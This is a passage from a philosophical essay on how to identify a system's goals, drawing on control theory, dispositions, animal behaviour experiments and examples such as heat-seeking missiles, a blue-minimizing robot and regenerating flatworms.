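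The same distinction matters in medicine. Two patients may both have a temperature of 40 °C, one from an infection and the other from heatstroke. In a fever, the body's reference value has risen, and cooling the patient can set off shivering that brings the temperature back up. In heatstroke, the reference value hasn't risen, but the body can't get rid of heat fast enough. The two patients therefore respond differently to cooling.

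Other mismatches involve no fault at all. Someone who goes to the kitchen for a glass of water drinks it and leaves, but a system that reaches an attractor stays there. Some goals also move, as prey does, and some are activities. A juggler's goal might be to keep three balls in the air, which a repeating loop of states describes well enough. A pianist's goal may be to play a sonata, and this is neither a loop nor a final state, since playing only the last chord would not achieve it. (A cat waiting at an empty mousehole raises a different difficulty, because it never gets to its goal state at all.)

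### Goals as transient attractors

Barandiaran and Rama reply that goals are a special kind of attractor, temporary and part of a wider organisation of habits and skills. They mention heteroclinic orbits, paths from one unstable state to another. Such a state draws the system in from some directions and lets it go in others, so the system stays near it for a time and then moves on. These states therefore aren't attractors in the strict sense. Barandiaran and Rama compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, and don't attempt a precise mathematical account. The ball's weight changes the slopes that guide it, much as an agent's actions change the conditions for its later actions. When the agent reaches a goal, the sheet changes shape and a different valley can form. They warn that the agent corresponds to whatever shapes the sheet, not to the ball, which is passive.

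Goals also nest inside one another. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The fridge and pantry have none and the shop has the wrong brand, but the guest finds some at a nearby café, then goes back for the glass, which is by the sink instead of in the cupboard. The café attracted the guest only while the guest had no ginger ale, and the guest didn't stay there because getting the drink was one part of a larger goal. Barandiaran and Rama place maintaining the agent's own organisation of behaviour at the top of this hierarchy.

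What an agent does after it succeeds or fails is important evidence about its goal. After a success, it should move on to something else. If it carries on, we have reason to doubt that its action was directed towards that goal. This is almost the opposite of requiring the agent to stay in its goal state for ever. After a failure, it should adjust what it does, try another way, or give up and turn to something that makes sense given its other goals. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does none of these things.

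Barandiaran and Rama think of error as a lack of coordination between means and ends. Their main example is a mistake that infants of 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama count this as a mistake because they see reaching A as a means to finding the toy. If a goal were whatever a movement ends in, reaching A would have been the infant's goal, and the infant would have succeeded.

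Their reply handles most of the mismatches well. Death ends the organisation in which goals come and go, so it is not itself a goal. But an investigator can no longer identify goals from a list of attractors alone, and has to know which states serve as means to which others. The account also excludes simple machines. They say that a robot that halts after finishing a task may just have followed a sequence of instructions, and that the outcome is a success only to the person watching. Anyone who thinks that heaters and missiles have goals needs another way to identify those goals.

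### Aircraft or hot spots

A heat-seeking missile chasing a jet could be seeking aircraft or hot spots. While the engine is the only hot spot in the sky, both descriptions fit every turn the missile makes. If the pilot drops a decoy flare and the missile turns after it, only the second description still fits. The missile's control is still working, because it corrects for the wind and for the flare's fall.

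In this case, the missile is seeking hot spots, although its designers wanted it to seek aircraft. It measures nothing that differs between a flare and an engine, apart perhaps from brightness, so nothing it could detect later would turn it back towards the jet. This makes it different from a duck that lands beside a wooden decoy by mistake. The duck is looking for other ducks, and it usually leaves once it gets close enough to see the difference.

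Each such trial can distinguish between only some descriptions of the goal. Some later missiles compare two bands of infrared, because ordinary flares and engines give off different mixtures. If one of these missiles ignores a flare, it isn't just seeking the hottest spot. It might be seeking aircraft, or anything with an engine's mixture of infrared. Testing it with a flare that matches an engine's mixture would distinguish between those two possibilities.

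### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. A controlled variable is one that a system keeps near a reference value by acting against disturbances. Behaviour has many results, most of which the system doesn't control, and the test picks out those it does. In outline, the investigator takes these steps:

1. Name a variable that the system might be controlling.
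2. Choose a disturbance, and work out how much it would change the variable if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough for the system to cope, and measure the change.
4. Reject the variable if it changes about as much as predicted. If it changes much less, check that the system's own actions made the difference.
5. Check that the system senses the variable, for example by blocking a sensor to see whether control fails.
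6. Repeat the test with rival variables, using disturbances that affect one and not the other.

The heater could be controlling either the average temperature of the room or the temperature at its sensor. Putting a candle under the sensor tests which. The heater's output falls, so the sensor warms much less than it otherwise would, while the rest of the room gets colder. The heater is therefore controlling the temperature at the sensor.

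*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) gives the example of a man who gets tired carrying a sofa into his living room. An observer might wonder whether his purpose is to tire himself out. To find out, the observer could offer to carry the sofa for him. The man will refuse if he wants to be tired and accept gladly if he wants the sofa moved. The observer could also drag the sofa back towards the truck, which the man will resist only if the sofa's position matters to him.

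Yin also used the test on six hungry rats, which pressed a lever for food pellets. He raised the average number of presses needed for each pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. At their original pressing rate, the rats would have ended up earning pellets a quarter as fast. Instead they pressed faster, and the supply stayed roughly constant. Yin concluded that the rats controlled their rate of reward. This is good evidence against theories that predict less pressing for less reward, but it doesn't show which variable the rats controlled. Every pellet weighed 45 milligrams, so the test couldn't distinguish between control of the number of pellets per hour and control of the weight of food per hour, though repeating it with smaller pellets could.

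The test can also distinguish a place from a movement. Yin describes frogs whose brains experimenters had disconnected from their spinal cords. Such a frog still uses a hind leg to wipe an irritant off its foreleg, and it changes the movement to hit the same spot whether the foreleg lies parallel to the body or sticks out at a right angle. The infants who reach for A show the opposite pattern. According to Barandiaran and Rama, when an experimenter moves infants who have been going left to A to the other side of the table, they keep going to their own left and so find the toy at B. That doesn't make "going left" their goal, since repetition alone is not compensation.

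If a system misses a state because the disturbance was too strong, that is little evidence that the state isn't its goal, as with the missile that misses after a late swerve. Yin makes the same point about cuttlefish, which shoot out their tentacles at prey and miss if an experimenter pulls the prey away at the last moment.

### The blue-minimizing robot

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a harder case in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot moves forward a set distance and sweeps the scene with a camera. If the blue component of the image passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the corresponding part of the scene, and then moves on. Someone watching would probably say its goal is to reduce the number of blue objects in the world.

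Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object, and the robot fires at the hologram and ignores the projector. When he puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, yellow things register as blue and the robot starts to destroy them. The robot does nothing to stop anyone from fitting the lens. Adding a module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms makes no difference, because the module doesn't control the laser.

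Powers's test lets us compare two variables, the number of blue objects and the amount of blue the camera registers. The table shows what happens to each after a disturbance, assuming that the laser destroys solid objects.

| Disturbance | Number of blue objects | Blue that the camera registers |
|---|---|---|
| Blue blocks in the robot's path | rises, then falls back | rises, then falls back |
| Blue and yellow blocks in its path, with the inverting lens on | rises and stays up | rises, then falls back |
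| Blue blocks behind the robot | rises and stays up | does not rise |
| A blue hologram in its path | does not rise | rises and stays up while in view |

The blocks in the robot's path don't distinguish between the two variables, but the lens does, and it favours the camera's reading. The blocks behind the robot confirm that it doesn't control the number of blue objects in general. The robot also fires at the hologram, which isn't a blue object, and doesn't remove the blue from the image. This seems to count against both descriptions, but no laser could remove that blue, so the hologram may be a disturbance too strong for the robot to overcome.

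Alexander rejects any description of this kind. He thinks that giving the robot a goal such as "minimise the colour that registers as blue, except for holograms" would be like overfitting a curve. The robot just does what its program specifies, so he calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He is right that it minimises nothing. A system that minimised the blue in its image by any available means might destroy its own camera. But a control system needn't use every available means. The heater doesn't shut the window, and Yin notes that a body would go on sweating even if an experimenter made the sweat heat the room. The camera description also doesn't need an exception for the lens, because it correctly predicts that the robot will shoot yellow things.

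It is less clear whether the robot compensates enough to count as controlling anything. If a block still registers as blue after the first shot, the robot fires again on the next sweep, so the result of one action affects the next. But if someone knocks the laser five degrees out of line, every shot misses by five degrees, and the robot never corrects its aim. At most, it controls the blue in front of its camera, over a narrow range of disturbances and only where lasers remove blue things. In a room full of holograms, the robot would keep firing, but its shots would not reduce the blue, so the feedback loop would be broken.

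### What the test leaves undecided

A system may control several variables at once. The man with the sofa controls his grip, his balance and the sofa's position, and all three would pass the test. We can find out which are means by making them conflict. If the sofa starts to slip, he changes his grip to save it, so the grip serves the sofa's position. The guest at the party gives up on the fridge and the shop but not on the ginger ale. Powers describes organisms as hierarchies of control systems, in which higher systems set the reference values of lower ones. A test on a lower system can therefore reveal a variable that the system does control but that isn't the behaviour's ultimate goal.

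The test also favours variables close to the sensors. No system can correct a disturbance that doesn't affect anything it senses, so with a good enough fake, the signal can always stay the same while the object changes. If this were enough to show that the goal is the signal, nobody would ever have the goal of moving a sofa, only of having the experience of a sofa in the right place. Powers does hold that organisms control their perceptions. But the man would object if he found out that his sofa was a hologram, and he could find out by sitting on it. The robot has no other measurement that could change what it does. The more independent ways a system has of checking on an object and changing its behaviour as a result, the more reasonable it is to say that its goal concerns the object rather than a particular signal.

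Other variables always vary together, sometimes only because nobody has varied them separately. If a species has always lived where every red berry is sweet, observers in the wild can't tell whether it seeks redness or sweetness, but an experimenter could find out by dyeing berries. In other cases no experiment can separate the variables. The temperature of a gas and the average energy of its molecules' motion rise and fall together by physical law, so a heater behaves the same whichever of them we say it controls.

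A person can want a state under one description and not under another, even when both describe the same state. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same person. Moving Jocasta would have moved his mother too, so watching whether he still pursued her could not have shown which description fitted his goal. Telling him who she was would have shown it, because he would have called off the wedding.

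## Judging systems that never reach their goal

Most of the systems discussed so far reach their goals at least some of the time, but plenty of goal-directed behaviour never succeeds. Barandiaran and Rama point out that describing a system in terms of goals presupposes that it might not achieve them. The philosopher Lowell Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, complained that theories like Braithwaite's are "trial and success" theories. They attribute a goal to a system only after someone has watched systems of that kind reach an outcome by various routes and despite various disturbances.

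### Failure, absence and impossibility

A torpedo can miss because of its own feedback. Suppose its rudder turns it half a degree per second for each degree of error, as in the earlier steering rule, but responds to the error from five seconds ago. The torpedo has been pointing 20 degrees left of a distant ship when the steering comes on. After two seconds it points straight at the ship, but the rudder is still responding to the old error, so the torpedo keeps turning. It swings 40 degrees right of the ship after seven seconds and about 73 degrees left after sixteen. With this rule, the swings die away if the delay is shorter than about 3.1 seconds and grow if it is longer.

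This is undamped feedback. A correction that arrives late enough adds to the swing instead of reducing it, so Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the feedback as becoming positive at certain frequencies. They compare a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

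In both examples, the 1943 paper relies on more than the behaviour to identify the goal. The machine is "designed with the purpose" of hitting the light, and the patient has been asked to drink. Yet the same paper distinguishes a designer's purpose from purposeful behaviour.

Okasha mentions a salmon that swims back to the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. The salmon can't reach the stream by different routes or correct its course by the stream's scent. We could reply that other salmon got home in earlier years, or that this one learned the scent when it was young, which might satisfy the 1943 paper's requirement of signals from the goal "at some time". Neither reply covers the nineteenth-century astronomers who searched for Vulcan, a planet they believed orbited closer to the sun than Mercury. No search for Vulcan ever succeeded, and nobody ever received a signal from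 it.

The astronomers might have found Vulcan if it had existed, but some goals are impossible in a stronger sense. Douglas Ehring, another critic of Nagel, imagines a man called Smith trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Given the laws of physics, Smith would fail in any circumstances. Other people have tried to square the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Lindemann showed in 1882 that this is impossible, so even different laws of physics would not have helped them.

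### The cat at the empty mousehole

Dropping the requirement that the system ever succeeds isn't enough, because the same behavior can then fit many different goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, who explained this problem in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), called it the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. We would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching is also consistent with trying to catch a bird, and with indefinitely many other goals.

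Suppose the cat's behaviour and organisation leave open whether it is after a mouse or a bird. If behaviour is only evidence of a goal, we just don't have enough evidence yet. The case is a bigger problem for Nagel's constitutive claim, because nothing else seems able to settle which animal the cat is after.

A natural reply is that the cat's goal depends on what it would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, turned when it turned, and caught it. The system-property theory already needs claims of this kind to define a disturbance. Tugby notes that Nagel himself says what the kidneys would have done if the blood had contained more water. The reply also keeps the theory reductive, provided the other circumstances can be described without words like "goal" or "intention".

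Scheffler answered that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but this doesn't show that it was crouching there to get cream.

We can partly meet this objection by asking what the crouching depends on. If someone bricked up the mousehole while the cat watched, the cat would probably leave. If someone emptied the cream jug in the kitchen, it would stay where it was. These facts about hypothetical behaviour favour the view that the cat's goal is a mouse rather than cream. The fact that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared does not, because it would also drink cream if some appeared.

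### Finks, antidotes and mimics

Tugby shows that this debate closely resembles one about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Similarly, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse, by persistent means, if one came out of the hole. Both analyses face three kinds of counterexample.

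A fink removes the disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin's example is a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow on contact, yet the wire is live until then. Similarly, the cat's owner might be ready to offer it fish, which it much prefers, the moment a mouse appears. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and never catch it, even though it was crouching there to catch one. Nissen used similar cases against Nagel in 1981, more than a decade before Martin's paper. One was a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up if he saw an intimidating lock.

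David Lewis repaired the analysis of dispositions by adding that the thing must keep the internal property responsible for the disposition for long enough to respond. For the cat, we would ask what would happen if a mouse appeared *and* the cat kept certain physical and psychological properties until the chase was over. This excludes the fish. But the repair works better for wires than for cats, because a cat can't chase anything without changing internally, so we have to say which properties must stay the same. For a missile, we could list its seeker, guidance program and fins. For the cat, the obvious candidate is its desire for the mouse, but that desire can't simply be assumed in a reductive theory.

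Even if we could complete the list, there would still be antidotes, which block the result from outside without changing the thing itself. In an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, a pile of uranium above a critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it. In the cat's case, a sheet of glass over the mousehole would be an antidote. When the mouse appears, the cat still has all its properties and pounces, but it hits the glass.

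We could allow for failure by requiring only that the cat would move towards the mouse and turn when the mouse turned. The cat behind the glass passes this test until it hits the glass. But a kitten that likes chasing mice and has no interest in catching them also passes, so the weaker test makes it harder to tell one goal from another.

A mimic produces the right result without the disposition. Lewis imagined a polystyrene dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, which so annoys someone nearby that he tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, so the simple analysis wrongly counts it as fragile. Ehring's bird of prey does something similar for goals. It systematically misses slightly, so that it wounds its prey and rarely kills it. Its actual and hypothetical behaviour both suggest that its goal is to wound, but by stipulation its goal is to kill. (Tugby adds that we could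 also treat this as an antidote case, if the prey cast strange shadows that disorientate the bird.)

The stipulation matters a great deal here. If the bird would chase its wounded prey again, or finish off an animal that can't move, then its hypothetical behaviour does distinguish killing from wounding, and the analysis was only applied to too few situations. If instead the bird would behave in every possible situation exactly as if it wanted to wound, Nagel could deny that it has the goal of killing. Ehring's description assumes that there is a further fact about the bird's goal, and the two sides disagree about whether there could be such a fact. So the bird is a good counterexample to a simple analysis, but it is much less clear that it refutes every analysis in terms of behaviour.

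### "Unless something prevents it"

We could try to cover all these cases by saying that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a proviso of this kind on Braithwaite's behalf. Tugby objects that we can't list all the possible obstacles, because there are indefinitely many. If we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts only to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

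Anything would reach any given state unless something prevented it. A stone on a hillside would fly to the moon if gravity and other things didn't prevent it. If that were enough for having a goal, the stone would have the goal of reaching the moon, as well as the goals of reaching the sea and of staying where it is.

We can avoid this emptiness by specifying a range of disturbances in advance. If we claim that a missile can correct any swerve of up to 24.5*t*² metres, one smaller swerve that it failed to correct would refute the claim. We could do the same for the cat by considering only cases with one healthy mouse, no glass and no fish.

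But the result then depends on the range. Ehring's bird wounds and doesn't kill if the range includes only fast, healthy prey, but it may kill if the range includes prey that can't move. An investigator has to choose between these ranges, and choosing the one in which the bird "shows what it is really after" would assume the answer. So choosing a range in advance lets the investigator state exactly what the tests are meant to establish, but it doesn't tell us what it is to have a goal.

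A suitable range may also not exist. For the torpedo with the five-second delay, any error, however small, leads to growing swings. We could vary the torpedo itself instead. If an engineer reduced its response from 0.5 to 0.2 degrees per second for each degree of error, the swings would die away despite the delay, which seems to support the view that it was seeking the ship all along. But if we may alter the machine, we could also reverse the sign of its response, and then a machine that steers away from ships would count as seeking them. Some changes seem to help a machine reach its goal and others to give it a new one, and we need a way to tell them apart.

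A more promising approach is to count cases. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, so an occasional fink or antidote makes no difference. For goals, the proportion would have to be quite low, because many predators fail in most of their hunts. But the cat would get the cream in a far larger share of the cases with cream than it would catch the mouse in the cases with a mouse, so any proportion low enough to make catching the mouse a goal would also make getting the cream one.

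### Basins of states that nobody visits

The attractor account handles some failures better, because the rule for how a system changes also covers states the system never visits. Suppose someone grabs the lever of the light switch at 0.5 while it is moving to "on". The lever never gets there, but it was in the basin of "on" when it was stopped. The same goes for a missile shot down halfway to its target, if we accept a collision course as an attractor over a limited period. These claims have content because the rule determines where each state leads without reference to a goal.

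Finks and antidotes, however, can change the rule. If the cat's owner always offers fish when a mouse appears, a model that includes the owner will not end with a captured mouse, though a model without the owner may. We then have to choose the right system to model instead of the right range of circumstances.

Undamped feedback is harder for the account to handle. If the delayed torpedo has pointed straight at the ship for the last five seconds, it will keep doing so, which makes this a fixed point. But the smallest error grows, so the fixed point isn't an attractor, just as the light switch's middle position isn't. In practice, a rudder can turn only so far, so the swings would eventually stop growing and the torpedo would weave from side to side at a steady width. This weaving is an attractor, a limit cycle like the clock's, so the account implies that the torpedo's goal is to weave.

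We could include the water in the salmon's home stream as part of the state, as we did with the door between the cat and its food. States with water in the stream may well lead the salmon home. But the stream is dry, so the salmon's actual state leads somewhere else, perhaps to another stream or to the fish's death, and this can't be what the salmon was swimming towards.

Impossible goals don't correspond to any state. Smith wants his ship to exceed the speed of light, but a description of its dynamics gives that speed as a limit, which the ship keeps approaching as long as its engine runs. Someone trying to square the circle might settle into *believing* that he had succeeded, but he would be dismayed to learn that he had achieved only this belief.

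### Goal-directedness as a power

Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help to pick out a goal, but he thinks it better to appeal directly to internal factors, such as a representation of the goal state. Tugby explores a different option, modelled on how the debate about dispositions developed. After the counterexamples of the 1990s, many philosophers stopped trying to analyse dispositions and began to treat them as real, irreducible properties, or "powers". Salt that never touches water is still soluble. On this view, it would dissolve in water because it is soluble, so its solubility doesn't consist in the fact that it would.

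In the same way, goal-directedness could be a plastic and persistent power that certain complex systems have. A power is by nature directed at a particular kind of result, whether or not that result occurs. The cat at the empty hole then has a power directed at catching mice, and the fish and the glass only interfere with it. This account needs no special treatment of failure and covers both animals and machines. It also explains why disturbance tests are useful, because a system's behaviour under disturbance is evidence of the power, though it is not the power itself.

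The account is less helpful for identifying *which* goal a system has. The cat presumably has a power to get cream as well as a power to catch mice. A defender can say that its crouching exercises the second power and not the first, but must then explain what makes that true, which is very close to Scheffler's original question. The delayed torpedo is also a difficult case, because its failure comes from its own construction, and it isn't obvious that something that would always miss has a power to hit. Tugby leaves open whether the account can accommodate impossible goals.

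Philosophers also disagree about what the directedness of a power is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. Others, including Tugby in earlier work, treat it as a relation between properties, so that solubility relates to dissolving in general even if no particular lump of salt ever dissolves. Nick Kroll takes it to be a basic fact that something with a disposition is in a state directed at an end, whereas Nagel aimed to describe goal-directed systems without teleological terms. Tugby allows that a system's power may be grounded in the powers of its parts, but denies that this reduces it to them. He also accepts that if the required plasticity and persistence are low enough, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, including the marble's.

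In a 2025 review of the book in which Tugby develops this proposal, Alexander Bird raises a case that powers don't seem to explain. It resembles the heater with the faulty dial. A thermostat's numbers have slipped, so it heats the room to 18 °C when the user sets it to 20. A correctly labelled thermostat set to 18 has exactly the same powers and does the same thing, yet only the second achieves its goal. Tugby could reply that the only goal the first thermostat fails to achieve is its user's.

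Bird also doubts that the proposal requires irreducible teleology. An opponent can replace Tugby's powers with ordinary properties and laws of nature, such as mass and the law of gravitation. The two views differ about what would happen if the laws were different, but they explain the same events in the actual world. If a power is end-directed because it is connected with its result, then a law that connects a property with the same result seems to be end-directed too. A reductionist who finds nothing teleological in the law of gravitation can therefore accept much of what Tugby says about interference and failure without accepting that goals are irreducible. The reductionist still has to explain why the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than for cream.

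## Looking inside for a stored goal

The cat's behaviour at the mousehole is consistent with waiting for a mouse or waiting for cream, but the cat may have an internal state that stands for a mouse and no active one that stands for cream. Some philosophers and biologists go further and hold that a system has a goal only if it has an internal representation of that goal, meaning a state that stands for the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If they are right, a system could pass every disturbance test and still have no goal.

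### The exchange of 1950

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every definition in the 1943 paper. Taylor noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour so broadly that a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. Taylor took the "correlation" in their definition of a goal to mean only that the object stands in some relation to something else. But everything ends up in some relation to everything else. A torpedo that hits a ship also ends up a certain distance from the harbour and a certain height above the seabed. Taylor doubted that anyone could say which outcome is a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes, such as those of the navy that fired the torpedo.

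In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper but gave no account of purpose himself. They held that science can use the concept of purpose only if observers can recognise it in the act, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever performs it. If a dog's pursuit of a rabbit counts as purposeful on that basis, so does a torpedo's pursuit of a ship. They argued that science should study people, dogs and torpedoes by the same methods, but did not claim that people and dogs are no more than torpedoes.

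Taylor accepted the criticism and gave an account in a rejoinder in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* as the other two papers. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the thing that behaves desires some outcome and acts in a way that it believes will bring the outcome about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that people can know their own purposes without watching their own behaviour.

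The last point shows that we can learn about a purpose in ways other than observing behaviour, but it doesn't show what a purpose is. Taylor's account also stretches the concept of belief too far. If the man can believe something about his chair without thinking about it, Taylor needs a reason to deny that the torpedo tacitly believes that turning left will bring it closer to the noise. He can't just say that the torpedo is a machine, because the dispute is about whether machines can have purposes. He needed to explain which inner states count as desires and beliefs.

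### Wants, programs and represented goals

Woodfield's 1976 answer started from people. He held that the core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting something, and that a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The broader concept could cover the torpedo, if its steering signal is enough like a want. Okasha agrees that Nagel's tadpole doesn't fit even the broader concept, because its genetic material isn't much like a desire or a belief. Woodfield also has to say which resemblances matter, since anything resembles anything else in some respect.

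Mayr defined goal-directedness without referring to wanting. In his account, a goal-directed process is guided by an evolved program that encodes an endpoint, and the process stops when it reaches that endpoint. Since the program exists before the process starts, nothing has to act backwards in time. A "closed" program is fixed in the genes, while an "open" one can also take in what an animal learns. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal has a mental representation of the goal, as he thought many birds and mammals do.

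Besides raising the knee reflex, Nagel objected that the notion of an open program is obscure. Mayr had excluded "automatic" processes, which merely follow physical law, but Nagel argued that applying this exclusion consistently would also rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to keep. Okasha has a more damaging objection from genetics. Whether a cell uses a gene often depends on signals from its surroundings, so the genome is not a fixed list of instructions that starts a process and controls it to the end. Okasha thinks the program is at best a metaphor.

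Frederick Adams and Roger Faber, writing in the late 1970s and the 1980s, combined representation with feedback. On this kind of account, an error must control what the system does, as in the 1943 paper, but the system must also contain a state that represents the goal. This second requirement helps explain how a system can fail to reach its goal, because a system can represent a state that it never reaches.

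Okasha gives two reasons for preferring inner accounts in general. First, a process's actual behaviour is compatible with many different goals, as the cat's is. Appeals to hypothetical behaviour may help, but he thinks philosophers' experience with this kind of repair elsewhere shows that it is better to look inside. Second, people are often neither persistent nor plastic. Someone may practise the guitar for a week, then give it up for pottery. We still count the practising as goal-directed, even though it has little in common with the regulation of body temperature, and Okasha thinks we do so because a mental representation of the goal lies behind it.

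The first reason depends on our being able to tell what an inner state represents. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it as readily as at a fly. If a physiologist found the brain state that triggers the snap, inspecting it would leave open whether it represents flies or small dark moving things, just as watching the frog did, because the state occurs in both cases. Looking inside can still settle some cases. If the crouching cat's behaviour depends on a state that the smell of mice produces and the smell of cream does not, we have good reason to rule out cream as its goal, though we may not be able to rule out "small furry animal".

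Okasha's warning against confusing how we detect a goal with what a goal is also applies to the inner accounts. Representations may best explain how cats hunt, but that wouldn't show that having a goal consists in having a representation, because bacteria might have goals and pursue them without representations.

The philosopher Michael Trestman accepts two kinds of goal-directedness. Implicit goal-directedness is purely causal and requires only that a system's behaviour converge on an outcome. Explicit goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal state. A single animal can have one goal of each kind. For example, a trained hawk might hunt to please its master, who has gone missing. Its dives converge on rabbits, but the goal it represents is a pleased master. Trestman suspects that only explicit goals can be impossible under the laws of nature, as in Smith's attempt to outrun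 light.

He also argues that biologists need the implicit notion, because they can often work out what an animal's behaviour converges on before they know anything about the mechanism. That is a good reason to keep both notions. The distinction also makes the 1950 exchange look partly like a dispute about a word, with Taylor describing explicit goals and his opponents implicit ones. But an account of implicit goals must still exclude the marble and establish whether the goal is the mouse or the cream, without using representations.

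### Spoiling the food that a rat works for

If some goals are explicit, investigators need more than a measure of persistence to detect them. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed, rather than habitual, only if it depends on whether the animal currently wants the outcome. He tested this by making the outcome worthless to the animal, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

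In an experiment that he published with C. D. Adams in 1981 (not the Adams who wrote about represented goals), hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and used lithium chloride to make the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the earned food, and for others it was the free food. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to refuse the earned food pressed less than the others.

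The design rules out two simpler explanations. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone could not explain why one group pressed less. And since no pellets arrived during the final test, those rats had never received a food they disliked by pressing the lever, so they could not have learned to press less that way. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad.

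Adams found the following year that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the food was spoiled pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would not eat. The second group's pressing had become a habit by Dickinson's criterion, although they would seem more goal-directed than the first group if judged by persistence alone.

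Rats might avoid the lever because the sight of it reminds them of the spoiled food and disgusts them, without any thought of what pressing would bring. Dickinson and his colleagues later replaced the lever with a pole that rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. When one food was spoiled, the rats pushed less in that food's direction. The sight of the pole can't explain this difference, because both directions involved the same pole. This is strong behavioral evidence that the rats stored something about which action led to which food, obtained without looking inside them.

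Dickinson's second criterion was that the animal must be sensitive to the causal link between action and reward. If an experimenter moves the reward from one action to another, for example, the animal has to be able to learn the change. Okasha considers this too strict, since an animal could act on something like a want and a belief without being able to learn new causal links. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. One candidate is the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young. Carolyn Ristau found that the display closely follows the predator's position and movements, and concluded that the bird wants to lead the intruder away.

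### Spiders that take the long way round

Okasha admits that his criterion is vague. It also depends on how good we are at thinking of simpler explanations. Spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, look very much as if they plan their routes. When a *Portia* can't reach its prey directly, it looks over the surroundings for some time and then takes a roundabout route, even if this means losing sight of the prey.

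Okasha reports a much simpler explanation from the psychologist Louise Barrett. At each moment, the spider moves one way or another depending on whether there is a horizontal line in its field of view, and this takes it to the prey by the most direct route. The rule works because a spider can usually walk along a continuous horizontal edge. The rule doesn't involve prey or require the spider to compare two complete routes, so Okasha thinks that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and get in the way of understanding it.

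In a 2016 study, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson put *Portia* and related spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. To reach a box, a spider had to climb down and take one of two walkways, sometimes passing the wrong one first. After leaving the tower, it could no longer see the prey. All 15 species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. A rule that responds only to what is in view can't easily explain this, so the spiders probably kept something in memory on the way down. They might have stored a representation of the prey, or just a route, such as "the walkway on the left", without the reason for taking it.

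A version of the devaluation test might separate these possibilities by checking whether a spider still takes the correct walkway after learning, on the way, that the prey is worthless. Without such a test, the detours are good evidence of an implicit goal but weaker evidence of an explicit one.

### Flatworms with a second head

The strongest evidence for stored goals outside nervous systems comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. If someone cuts off both ends of a worm, the middle normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In 2017, Fallon Durant and others in Michael Levin's laboratory reported soaking such pieces for about three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. When the experimenters cut the two-headed worms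 again in plain water, long after the octanol had gone, the middle pieces again grew two heads, even though nobody had altered the worms' genes.

The other treated pieces grew into normal-looking worms with one head and one tail. But when the experimenters cut these worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads, and later rounds of cutting gave similar results. The treatment had therefore changed what the worms might grow after an injury without changing their current shape.

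Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, describe planarian tissue as storing an electrical "pattern memory" of what to build if it is injured. They count this as a mental representation, though one that need not involve consciousness. They consider an agent to be a system that can promote its goals, including goals it never achieves, as when an embryo dies before birth. They judge whether words like "goal" and "memory" apply to a tissue by whether treating it that way improves prediction and control and leads to discoveries. They don't offer necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness.

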